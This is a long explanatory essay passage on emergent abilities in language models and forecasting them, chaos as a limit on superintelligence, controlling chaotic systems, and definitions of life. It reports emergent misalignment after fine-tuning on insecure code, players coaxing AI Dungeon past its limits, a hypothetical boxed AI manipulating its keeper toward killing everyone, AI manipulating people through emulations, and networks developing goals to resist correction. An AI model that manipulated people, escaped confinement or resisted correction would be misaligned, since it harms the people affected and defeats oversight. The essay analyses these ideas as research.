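Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a model's abilities can be unpredictable even when its loss is predictable. Their clearest example is three-digit addition by versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right. One with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, all versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30%. The largest version, with 280 billion weights, scored 60%.

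Both things can be true because the loss is an average over a huge variety of text. Three-digit sums make up a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from failing at them to doing them competently while its average loss barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the difference between daily weather and seasonal averages, though here the difference doesn't require chaos.

A model can also surprise people with an ability it already has, if nobody has tried the input that brings it out. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, ran on a version of GPT-3 that its makers had trained further for the game. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything. Testing before release doesn't solve this problem, because the testers have to think of the input first.

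### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases like GPT-3's addition. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training might be the cause, and proposed trying a different kind of network. But PaLM, a Google model of the same general kind as GPT-3, later beat chance at 540 billion weights, so GPT-3's results were a poor guide to the effect of further scaling.

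Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the score counts only answers with all ten tokens right, and mistakes are independent of one another, the model's score is p¹⁰:

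- 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 11%
- 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35%
- 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

The model's grasp of individual tokens improves steadily, but its score seems to take off. For a weaker model with p = 0.5, the score would be about 0.1%. A test with 100 questions would probably record no correct answers at all, and it would look as if the model completely lacked the ability. (Mistakes aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the curves look much like the published ones.)

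"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 and its relatives on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump became a smooth improvement when the scoring counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. Even under the stricter scoring, testing with many more questions showed that the smallest models did better than chance.

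Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed emergent abilities. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct multiple-choice option. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

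Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose accuracy was no better than chance. But they argued that strict marking was at best an incomplete explanation, because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tasks. They added that they couldn't use the smooth improvement in loss to predict the model size at which accuracy would jump.

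A practical objection is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A bank can't use a sum with one wrong digit, and a computer program with one wrong token may not run. For these users, a rise from 11% to 90% is a real change in what the model can do, even though p rose only from 0.80 to 0.99. Still, the calculation suggests that researchers could forecast such a change if they measured p precisely enough in small models and knew how it would grow.

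A score that improves smoothly can also mislead, because the improvement may have nothing to do with the ability the score is supposed to measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) criticise the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. It measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options per question, and the correct answer is equally often in each position. One model always gives 70% to the first option and 10% to each of the others. Another always gives 25% to every option. Neither has learned anything about the questions, yet the first has an average Brier score of 1.02 and the second 0.75.

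Du and colleagues propose comparing models by their loss instead of their size. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains even with smoother scores.

### Forecasting individual tasks

In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether the jumps in ability are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a review from August 2026, concludes that carefully chosen scores can remove some but not all of the irregularity. By then, much of the research had moved on to how well anyone can forecast a model's score on a given task.

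Researchers usually forecast a model's score on a task in two steps. They first predict the model's loss with a scaling law, then use the results of smaller models to work out what score goes with that loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often the second step is justified, using 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, were too noisy to read, or showed no trend.

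Experimental details also mattered. On a test of common-sense reasoning, one group's scores improved steadily while another's rose and fell, although both groups had trained their models on some of the same data. One difference was the number of answer choices each group gave its models. Lourie and colleagues relied on existing experiments, and they accept that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable.

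Some methods already do better than extending a line of scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one called PassUntil, which can measure even a tiny chance of solving a problem, such as that of a weak model that seems to score zero on 100 questions. The same review covers a method that predicts the loss on one set of text from the loss on another. It has worked for models trained with up to about twenty times as much computing as the ones used to make the forecast.

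### When a jump is a matter of luck

Nearly all of these studies train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many, changing only the random seed. They think the jumps are often real, in that a given model has either learned a skill or not, but that the size at which a model learns it depends partly on chance, and the probability of learning it can grow gradually with size. This conclusion doesn't fit either side of the dispute very well.

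One experiment trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds for each model size. At the smallest size, every run failed. Slightly larger models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly hadn't. As model size increased further, more runs succeeded. The most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average rose more smoothly.

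Suppose that 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, and a researcher trains one model of each. These are the possible results:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| Fails | Fails | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |

Most likely, an ability will seem to appear suddenly. About one time in six, the researcher will instead conclude that making the model bigger destroyed the ability. The same modest rise in the chance of success produces both impressions.

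Zhao and colleagues also checked whether strict scoring had created the two groups. They replaced it with a smooth measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, and still found the two groups.

To try this on a real language model without training it from scratch many times, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model in which Jones found chaos behind a repeating text. They randomised its last attention layer and output layer, then trained it again with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news articles and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero because the models didn't answer in the required format. With 10% questions, the runs split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% questions, all the runs scored about 25% or higher. A model three times the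 size reached that level with only 10% questions.

This split did not show up in the loss on the general training text, where the 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster. Developers who forecast the loss perfectly would still not have known which group their model would join. We should be careful about applying this to the largest models, because retraining a partly randomised network isn't the same as training one from scratch, and no one can afford 80 full runs of a commercial model.

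In the grammar experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. English speakers turn "The cat that has eaten can sleep" into "Can the cat that has eaten sleep?" by moving the main auxiliary verb. A cruder rule, moving whichever auxiliary comes first, would produce "Has the cat that eaten can sleep?" All the question examples in the training data fitted both rules. On new sentences where the rules differ, most of the six-layer models used the correct rule every time, but some used the wrong one every time. Testing the models on sentences like those in the training data could not have revealed this difference.

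Later work suggests that some of the luck arises during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia models trained with different seeds and found that some abilities appear abruptly and at unpredictable moments, when the model learns which earlier tokens it needs to attend to for the task.

Researchers may be able to predict some of these moments. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts of when each training run would develop induction heads. These are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever token followed it then will follow it again. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again, an induction head will favour "Potter" as the next word. The researchers based their forecasts on an earlier change inside the network, and the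 forecasts passed a test whose terms had been fixed in advance. This is encouraging, but induction heads are well studied, and the researchers knew what to look for.

### A behaviour that nobody was measuring

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a behaviour for which no one had a scaling law or a test. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they took language models already trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned them on examples in which the assistant writes code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general prompts. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Among the models they tried, it was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-weight coding version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

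Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as educational. So the flaws in the code can't be the whole cause, since a harmless reason for them prevented the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the change as an erosion of the models' earlier safety training.

Emergent misalignment was unexpected in a different way from GPT-3's sudden ability to add. Researchers knew that a model might learn addition, but not when. With emergent misalignment, they were surprised that two seemingly unrelated things were connected. Once Betley and colleagues had found the connection, other researchers could test for it. Complexity alone may not explain it, since fine-tuning may have brought out malicious behavior that the models had already learned from human writing.

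### Trends and expert forecasts

A combined score across many tests is easier to forecast than a score on one of them. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimates that the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. If we extend that trend from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, we get about 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 167.

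This trend has been less steady over a longer period. Before April 2024 the best score rose about half as fast, at roughly 8 points a year. Extending that earlier trend from GPT-4's score of about 126 in March 2023 would have given a forecast of about 154 for September 2026, which is 13 points too low. Even a good forecast of the index is little help in predicting which new tasks a model will be able to do.

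Experts haven't been especially good at forecasting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events in general. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The underestimate concerns how fast AI systems improve on tests that already existed when the experts made their forecasts.

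People have therefore been best at forecasting properties they could already measure in smaller models and average over many cases. Forecasts of particular skills have a mixed record, and forecasts of which rule or habit a model will learn in a given training run are worse. Nobody made forecasts about behaviours they had not thought to test for, such as emergent misalignment.

A life-like property could fall into any of these groups. For example, if researchers had a test for whether AI systems can copy themselves, and smaller models sometimes passed it, they could try to forecast how often larger ones would pass. If they had no such test, the property could appear without warning. However, most of the surprises described here were failures to predict when a model would improve at a task people had set it.

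## Does chaos put a ceiling on intelligence, and does it rule out control?

The limits on prediction apply to machines as well as people. Jeffrey Heninger calculated that even a superb pinball player can't plan much more than a dozen bounces of the ball. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) imagine a superintelligence with unlimited thinking ability, memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that it would do hardly any better than a person at some tasks.

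Some tasks may be too easy for a superintelligence to do better than people. Most people learn as children to force a draw at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence could do no better. Other tasks are too hard for any intelligence. Heninger and Johnson say that these have a "low ceiling", and their *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives pinball as an example. Chess has no such ceiling near the human level, because computers have been better than the best human players since 1997.

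A low ceiling matters most for plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions. In a story described by AI Impacts, an AI locked in a box says something to its keeper. The remark slightly changes the keeper's tone with the next person he meets, and after many more steps that no human could follow, the AI has factories capable of killing everyone. Heninger and Johnson reply that some step will depend on a chaotic system, so no intelligence could know which words to say. Even modest uncertainty at each step makes such a plan likely to fail. If the AI can predict each of 20 steps with 90% reliability, the whole plan has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of working. Heninger and Johnson had heard this story only in conversation, and they accept that few people base their worries about AI on it.

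This part of their case is strong for exact predictions. Heninger and Johnson don't extend it to averages, which they think a superintelligence might forecast better than we do. But they warn that some chaotic systems have unpredictable averages too. For example, a system's starting state may determine which of several chaotic patterns it settles into, each with different statistics.

### Chaos in the brain

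Heninger and Johnson are especially interested in the human brain. If it amplifies tiny errors, no forecaster could predict some of a person's behaviour. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence and puts the Lyapunov time for chaos in neurons (here, the time an error takes to double) at less than a second. Errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds in a small network of guinea pig neurons, and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in recordings of brain activity during an epileptic seizure.

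Neurons can also switch between regular and chaotic activity. When experimenters showed humans and salamanders a light flashing fewer than nine times a second, the retina responded to every flash in the same way. At higher rates the response repeated only every second flash, then every fourth, and above 15 flashes a second it became chaotic. The one-weight neural network went through a similar sequence as its learning rate rose.

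Researchers have not settled whether a healthy brain as a whole is chaotic. AI Impacts considers the evidence of chaos clear for seizures, but notes that researchers disagree about recordings of ordinary brain activity, which may show only noise. RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, also described the question as under debate. Its researchers built a chaotic neural network and gave it information about an object's location. Individual neurons fired irregularly, but their average activity over time still carried usable information.

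Human behaviour may combine predictable periods with unpredictable changes. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes 3 to 12 days of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of twenty people as they socialised, slept and used their phones or computers. The brain networks formed stable states that predicted what people were doing. When behaviour changed, the networks moved chaotically through many configurations in bursts of rapid activity.

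AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy would stop matching it within about a second. This doesn't follow from a Lyapunov time of less than a second, because a small error has to double many times before it matters. An error of one part in a million has to double about 20 times before the copy diverges completely. That takes 6 to 10 seconds at the rate measured during seizures, and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the rate in the guinea pig neurons. The exact activity is soon lost in both cases, but a person's habits and knowledge last much longer.

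### Copying and manipulating people

Whole brain emulation would mean running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer. To make this practical, researchers need a scale at which the finer details average out. If single neurons behave chaotically, a simple model of each neuron may not be good enough, and researchers may have to simulate proteins or even atoms. Published estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain already range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second, depending partly on the level of detail. Heninger and Johnson say chaos makes emulation on an ordinary computer "wildly more difficult", and perhaps impossible.

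They are more careful about the brain itself. They call it "likely" that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but only "plausible" that some human abilities depend on amplifying atomic-scale uncertainty. If that were true, an ordinary computer might be unable to reproduce those abilities, which would make human-like AI harder to build.

However, an emulation could fail to predict a person and still think as well as that person does. Two perfect copies of an engineer would soon have different thoughts, but both could design a bridge. A LessWrong reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that whatever allows people to reach the Moon and survive in Antarctica must work systematically, so a computer program could work the same way. If the brain needs some unpredictability, a random-number generator could supply it. This seems a good answer to the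 worry about building human-like AI, though it doesn't make a particular person's thoughts easier to forecast.

Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos might make people harder to manipulate. If an AI could emulate someone accurately, it could try out thousands of messages on the copy and send the person whichever worked best. Without an accurate emulation, it would have to rely on general knowledge of how people behave. They find it "plausible" that the ceiling on manipulation is fairly low. They suggest checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have done to one another, but had not done so.

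Persuasion rarely needs exact predictions. If one advertisement persuades 6% of readers and another 4%, the advertiser can choose the better one without knowing what any particular reader will do. Another LessWrong reader points out that people already manipulate one another without superintelligence. Heninger and Johnson mainly have in mind precise, long-term control over one person. Chaos may prevent that, but it protects people much less from ordinary persuasion.

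### Does intelligence matter less in the long run?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply similar reasoning to companies and governments. They argue that the advantage of extra intelligence first grows and then shrinks as people try to look further ahead. For example, sophisticated weather models predict the next few days much better than simple rules do, but lose that advantage after a few weeks. Barak and Edelman call real-life systems with many people in them "chaotic" in a looser sense, since these systems may not meet the mathematical definition.

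They conclude that AI will be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. An engineer's design can be judged on its own merits, while it may take years to see whether a company's strategy works. So even if an AI could make long-term plans, they don't expect it to have much advantage over human leaders who have AI engineers and advisers.

As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests:

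| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
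| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman think that executives and politicians need to look further ahead than the professionals do, yet these leaders score lower. The two argue that if raw information-processing ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

The data support this only weakly. Executives of the largest companies score almost as well as lawyers, and well above executives of small companies, although running a large company presumably involves longer plans and more people. The scores also reflect who gets these jobs, so they don't measure how much better a cleverer person would do them. AI Impacts suggests that intelligence may trade off against other qualities executives need, such as charisma, which would produce the same pattern. And it isn't obvious that executives look further ahead.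 One reader objected that good software engineers need long-term plans, while many companies concentrate on the next quarter.

AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence brings smaller benefits in a chaotic system, but points out that good rules of thumb are themselves hard to work out. It thinks people with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete effectively with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. So Barak and Edelman's argument may show that the gap between a superintelligence and people with AI tools is smaller than we would expect, but not that it is close to zero.

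### Working around chaos

Without some qualification, the argument from chaos would also show that people can't achieve much. Farmers can't predict the weather on a given day three months ahead, yet they keep people fed by preparing for a range of weather. They store grain, irrigate fields and plant crops that suit the climate.

Chaos would put a ceiling just above human ability only if people had already found most of the useful regularities in the world. Nobody has shown this, and Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that we have missed. A LessWrong reader adds that a machine can be far more capable than people without being omniscient. He imagines an AI that faces the same physical limits as we do but does the work of 10 trillion unusually clever people, each thinking at 100 times human speed.

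An intelligent planner can also avoid chaos. As another reader notes, an expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it, away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Planners can change the system, too. A train's path is easy to predict because engineers put it on rails. AI Impacts includes these possibilities among its caveats and concludes that only some chaotic systems are truly unpredictable.

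A planner who can see what has happened doesn't need to predict the whole chain in advance. In the earlier plan, each of the 20 steps had a 90% chance of success. If the AI can detect a failed step and retry it once, each step's chance rises to 99%, and the whole plan's chance rises from about 12% to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. This assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which isn't always true.

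### Holding a chaotic system steady

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for controlling chaos with very small adjustments. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many repeating paths. A system exactly on one would follow it forever, but the paths are unstable, so the slightest error carries the system away. The method keeps the system near a chosen path by pushing it back each time it begins to leave.

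The logistic map shows how this works. We write its rule with an adjustable number r:

next x = r × x(1 − x)

At r = 3.9 the map is chaotic, but it has a fixed point at x = 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.744. A run that starts exactly there stays there. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) uses the method on this same fixed point. Call the distance from it the deviation. Close to the fixed point, a little calculus gives:

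next deviation ≈ −1.9 × deviation + 0.19 × change in r

If we leave r alone, the deviation nearly doubles with each step and switches sides. To make the next deviation zero, we need:

change in r ≈ (1.9 / 0.19) × deviation ≈ 10 × deviation

Here are two runs that start at 0.75, one without control and one in which we recalculate r at every step:

| Step | x with r fixed at 3.9 | x with r adjusted |
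|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 |
| 1 | 0.7313 | 0.7432 |
| 2 | 0.7664 | 0.7436 |
| 3 | 0.6981 | 0.7436 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.7436 |

The first adjustment raises r to about 3.964, the second lowers it to about 3.896, and after that r hardly needs to change. If we can change r by no more than 0.1, we have to wait until x is within 0.01 of the fixed point before we start adjusting r. A chaotic run comes this close on its own, typically within about a hundred steps.

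A chaotic system's sensitivity to small errors is useful for control because it also makes the system sensitive to small corrections. As *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains, a small adjustment to a system with a stable cycle changes the cycle only slightly, while similar adjustments to a chaotic system can select any of several very different patterns. The review lists successful experiments with this method on systems including a magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

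The controller needs to observe the system, but not very precisely. Suppose we can measure x only to within 0.001. We could then forecast an uncontrolled run for about nine steps before the error reached 0.1. But when we use the same measurements to adjust r, the deviation after each step is about 1.9 times the measurement error. We can therefore keep x within about 0.002 of the fixed point indefinitely, if nothing else disturbs it.

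The controller also needs a model, but only a local one. The two numbers 1.9 and 0.19 are enough, and they don't describe the map's behaviour anywhere else. Researchers can estimate such numbers from experimental measurements without knowing the system's equations.

Finally, the controller has to act quickly, because each step of delay multiplies the effect of the measurement error by another factor of 1.9. With a delay of three steps, x can miss the fixed point by 0.013, which is too far for our limited adjustments to correct reliably. For fast systems, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, calculate each adjustment one or more cycles in advance. Control therefore requires prediction only over the time it takes to respond.

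Control can still fail. *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization* studies how random disturbances can push a controlled logistic map away from its fixed point. Chaos also returns if the controller stops. In our example, a remaining deviation of about two millionths would then grow to 0.1 in about 17 steps.

Something similar may happen in living brains. AI Impacts describes experiments on the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells, where normal activity appeared chaotic. When the rabbit smelled something it had learned to recognise, the activity became regular and seemed to follow one of the unstable paths within the chaos. Each learned smell had its own path. So an outside signal can produce an orderly response in a chaotic brain, but this is far from controlling everything the rabbit does. AI Impacts argues that completely controlling a human brain would require corrections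 more than once a second, some at a microscopic scale inside the brain.

### Can people steer an AI they can't predict?

The same conditions apply to people who want to control AI. Even the sound version of Yampolskiy's proof shows only that people will fail to predict some choices made by a system that outperforms them. They may still be able to steer it if they can see what it is doing, know roughly how it will respond to a correction, and correct it before it does serious harm.

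None of this is guaranteed. Testing may miss a dangerous behaviour if it is rare. People may also misjudge the effect of a change. Researchers who fine-tuned models on insecure code, for example, did not expect the models to become harmful in general. An AI that acts much faster than people may leave them too little time to respond.

The logistic map is also unusually easy to control because it doesn't adapt to the controller. In *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives examples of systems that do. When a city builds new highways to reduce congestion, the extra space attracts more drivers, and traffic can end up worse than before. Firms move abroad to escape regulations, and bacteria evolve resistance to drugs. He argues that neural networks are complex adaptive systems too, so the usual engineering methods won't be enough to make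 them safe.

Steinhardt is particularly concerned about goals that belong to a whole system but not to its parts. An ant colony finds food and defends itself even though each ant follows simple rules. Organisations often act to preserve themselves and grow, whatever their official purpose. He thinks neural networks might develop such goals, which would give them a reason to resist correction.

One objection is that the neurons in an artificial network don't adapt to pursue their own interests, as drivers and firms do. Steinhardt replies that groups of neurons might, much as a compulsion in a human brain can produce reasons for its own continuation. A second reply is that an AI system also interacts with people who adapt, including users who try to get round its safeguards. This reply is stronger because it describes something that already happens, whereas Steinhardt wrote in 2023 that resistance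 to change and emergent goals were "not yet commonplace" in neural networks, though he expected them to arise.

One reader replied that "complex systems are hard to control" is partly circular, since people often call a system complex because they find it hard to understand. The reader also objected that Steinhardt's examples mostly involve a single attempt at control. People who try repeatedly can learn from each failure and improve the next attempt. For example, if a city's new highways fill up, the city can start charging drivers to use them.

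Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method also works by repeated correction, so this is a good reply to any claim that complexity alone makes control impossible. But the reply assumes that people survive their early mistakes and that what they learned still applies the next time. Both assumptions are less safe for systems that copy themselves or evolve quickly, many of which Steinhardt thinks people should build only with strong justification, or not at all. For example, too low a dose of an antibiotic kills the most vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, so the same dose works less well the next time.

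## What would make an artificial system alive?

Many biologists think the capacity to evolve, which lets bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, separates living things from everything else. Others think it matters more that a bacterium feeds itself, or that it continually rebuilds its own parts. Bacteria are alive by all these criteria, but whether software or a machine counts as alive depends on which criterion is used.

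The choice between definitions of life has affected research. In 1976 NASA's Viking landers tested Martian soil for signs of microbes feeding. The head of the biology team later said that one experiment's result would almost certainly have counted as evidence of life had there been no other data. But a different instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists put the first result down to unusual soil chemistry. Cleland and Chyba (2002) point out in *Defining 'Life'* that nobody had designed that instrument to detect life. People treated it as a test for life because they took life to mean organic chemistry, but it could have missed a million bacteria per gram of soil.

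### Evolution

The biochemist Gerald Joyce gave the best-known working definition of life, a "self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution", and NASA uses a version of it. A population undergoes Darwinian evolution if its members vary, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Evolution is the only natural process we know of that can produce something like an eye without a designer, which is a good reason to build a definition around it. The definition also gives life a clear starting point, when evolution began.

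The standard counterexample is the mule. A sterile mule eats and grows, but it can't have offspring and so can't evolve. Some defenders reply that Joyce was defining life as a whole, not individual living things. Cleland and Chyba say this needs some justification beyond rescuing the definition. A single fertile rabbit doesn't evolve either, because only populations evolve, as the astrobiologist Sara Walker notes in *AI Is Life*.

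The word "chemical" in Joyce's definition matters most for artificial systems. Taken literally, it means no computer program can be alive, however well it evolves, because a running program moves electric charge around without relying on chemical reactions. We could drop the word on the grounds that it only describes the life we have found so far. Walker asks whether all life must depend on chemistry, and Benner (2010), in an article also called *Defining Life*, argues that any definition gets its meaning from a theory. Anyone who keeps the word therefore needs a theory of why life has to be chemical.

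"Self-sustained" matters too. Benner explains that a living system shouldn't need constant outside intervention to keep going, whereas present AI systems depend on many people.

### Metabolism

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger started from a different puzzle in *What Is Life?* (1944). Ordered things tend to fall apart, yet a living body stays in good order for years. The second law of thermodynamics describes this tendency in terms of entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder:

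change in the body's entropy + change in its surroundings' entropy ≥ 0

A body can keep its own entropy from rising only by raising the entropy around it. Animals do this by eating food and giving off heat and waste.

A definition of life based on energy use alone includes too much. A refrigerator would qualify, because it takes in electricity, keeps its inside cold and heats the kitchen. So would flames and whirlpools, which the biologist John Maynard Smith gave as examples of things that keep their shape while their molecules constantly change. The definition may also exclude dry seeds, which can lie for years with almost no detectable metabolism and still sprout.

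In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (1999) replies that metabolism is necessary for life, but that people use the word in three senses:

- **Any use of energy.** Creatures that exist only in software qualify, because a computer uses electricity to run them.
- **An individual energy supply.** A creature has to collect, store and spend energy of its own. Software creatures fail, but some robots could qualify.
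- **Self-production.** A creature has to use energy to build and maintain its own body, through a fairly complex set of exchanges that keep one another in balance. Software fails, and so do robots without a biochemistry.

Boden's strictest sense of metabolism excludes the refrigerator, which uses energy but doesn't make refrigerator parts. The philosopher Hans Jonas also relied on metabolism in a 1966 book arguing that organisms are more than machines. The physicist Adam Frank discusses the book in *Why organisms are more than machines*. Much of what a kitten eats becomes part of the cat, while petrol passes through an engine without becoming part of it. Electricity passes through a computer chip in much the same way.

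### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined life solely by self-production. They called it autopoiesis, a system's continual production of its own parts and boundary. In a bacterium, the membrane holds molecules close enough together to react, and those reactions produce more membrane and everything else in the cell. A car factory doesn't meet this definition because it makes cars rather than its own parts, and a flame doesn't because it makes no boundary.

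Mules pass this test easily, but some much simpler systems are harder to classify. In the early 1990s, the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi and his colleagues in Zurich made tiny clusters of soap-like molecules that multiply by speeding up the production of more such molecules. The clusters arguably produce their own parts and boundary, but few people would call them alive.

Autopoiesis also doesn't require reproduction or evolution. A cell that repaired itself forever but never divided or changed would count as alive. Maturana and Varela accepted this because, in their view, something has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce. Leaving out evolution is a serious drawback for a biologist who cares mainly about how complex organisms came about.

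### Lineages that build improbable objects

Walker thinks definitions of life fail because they apply to individuals rather than lineages. She uses "life" to mean every object that can arise only through evolution and selection. Something is "alive" only if it is actively carrying out that process. A dead cat is life but isn't alive. Pencils and satellites are also life in this sense, and so is ChatGPT, which couldn't exist if humans had not evolved and developed language.

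Walker and the chemist Lee Cronin have tried to measure how strongly an object is evidence of such a history. In their assembly theory, they count the fewest joining steps needed to build the object from basic parts, if anything already built can be reused. For example, building the word ABRACADABRA from single letters takes seven steps. Three steps give ABRA, three more add C, A and D, and the last attaches a second ABRA. An object that takes many steps to build and exists in many copies probably didn't arise by chance.

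In 2021 Cronin, Walker and their colleagues reported that, in their tests, only material from living things contained molecules that take more than about 15 steps to assemble. The mineralogist Robert Hazen and others replied in 2024 that some molecular clusters found in minerals seem to need more steps than that.

Even if the measure works, most people will object that a pencil isn't life. Walker accepts that she uses the word differently from most people, and compares her usage to Newton's discovery that the Moon falls by the same rule as an apple. But in her view, AI is not a new form of life, because it belongs to the same 3.8-billion-year-old lineage as we do. Jarle Breivik (2026), a professor at the University of Oslo, similarly argues in *Kunstig intelligens er en ny form for liv* ("Artificial intelligence is a new form of life") that if human culture and technology are part of evolution,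 AI is a step in evolutionary history. AI could be such a step without any AI system being alive in the sense that a cat is.

### Do we need a definition?

Cleland and Chyba think it is too early to define life. We can define "bachelor" by examining how people use the word, because people invented the category, but this doesn't work for water. Before chemists had a theory of molecules, people could only list water's obvious properties, such as being wet, tasteless and good for thirst. Other liquids might also fit such a list, and different people would have listed different properties. Molecular theory allowed chemists to identify water as H₂O. Cleland and Chyba believe that biologists are still listing life's obvious properties, and will keep arguing over the definition until they have a comparable theory of life.

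They admit that no such theory may exist. Life might not be a natural category, in which case its definition will always be a choice about language. It is also hard to build a general theory from a single example. In *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, Rennard (2004) gives this as one of two reasons attempts to define life have reached deadlock. The other is that things seem to range continuously from inert to living, with no obvious place to draw a line.

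The philosopher Edouard Machery (2012) goes further in *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life*, arguing that defining life is either impossible or pointless. The everyday concept probably has no definition to discover, because psychologists have found that people don't generally sort things by definitions. Scientists will end up with several definitions, because they need them for different purposes. Researchers who study the origin of life need a definition loose enough to include very simple chemistry. People who claim to have created life in a computer need a demanding one, or critics will say their creations passed only because the test was easy. A Mars lander needs one it can apply without waiting to see whether something evolves.

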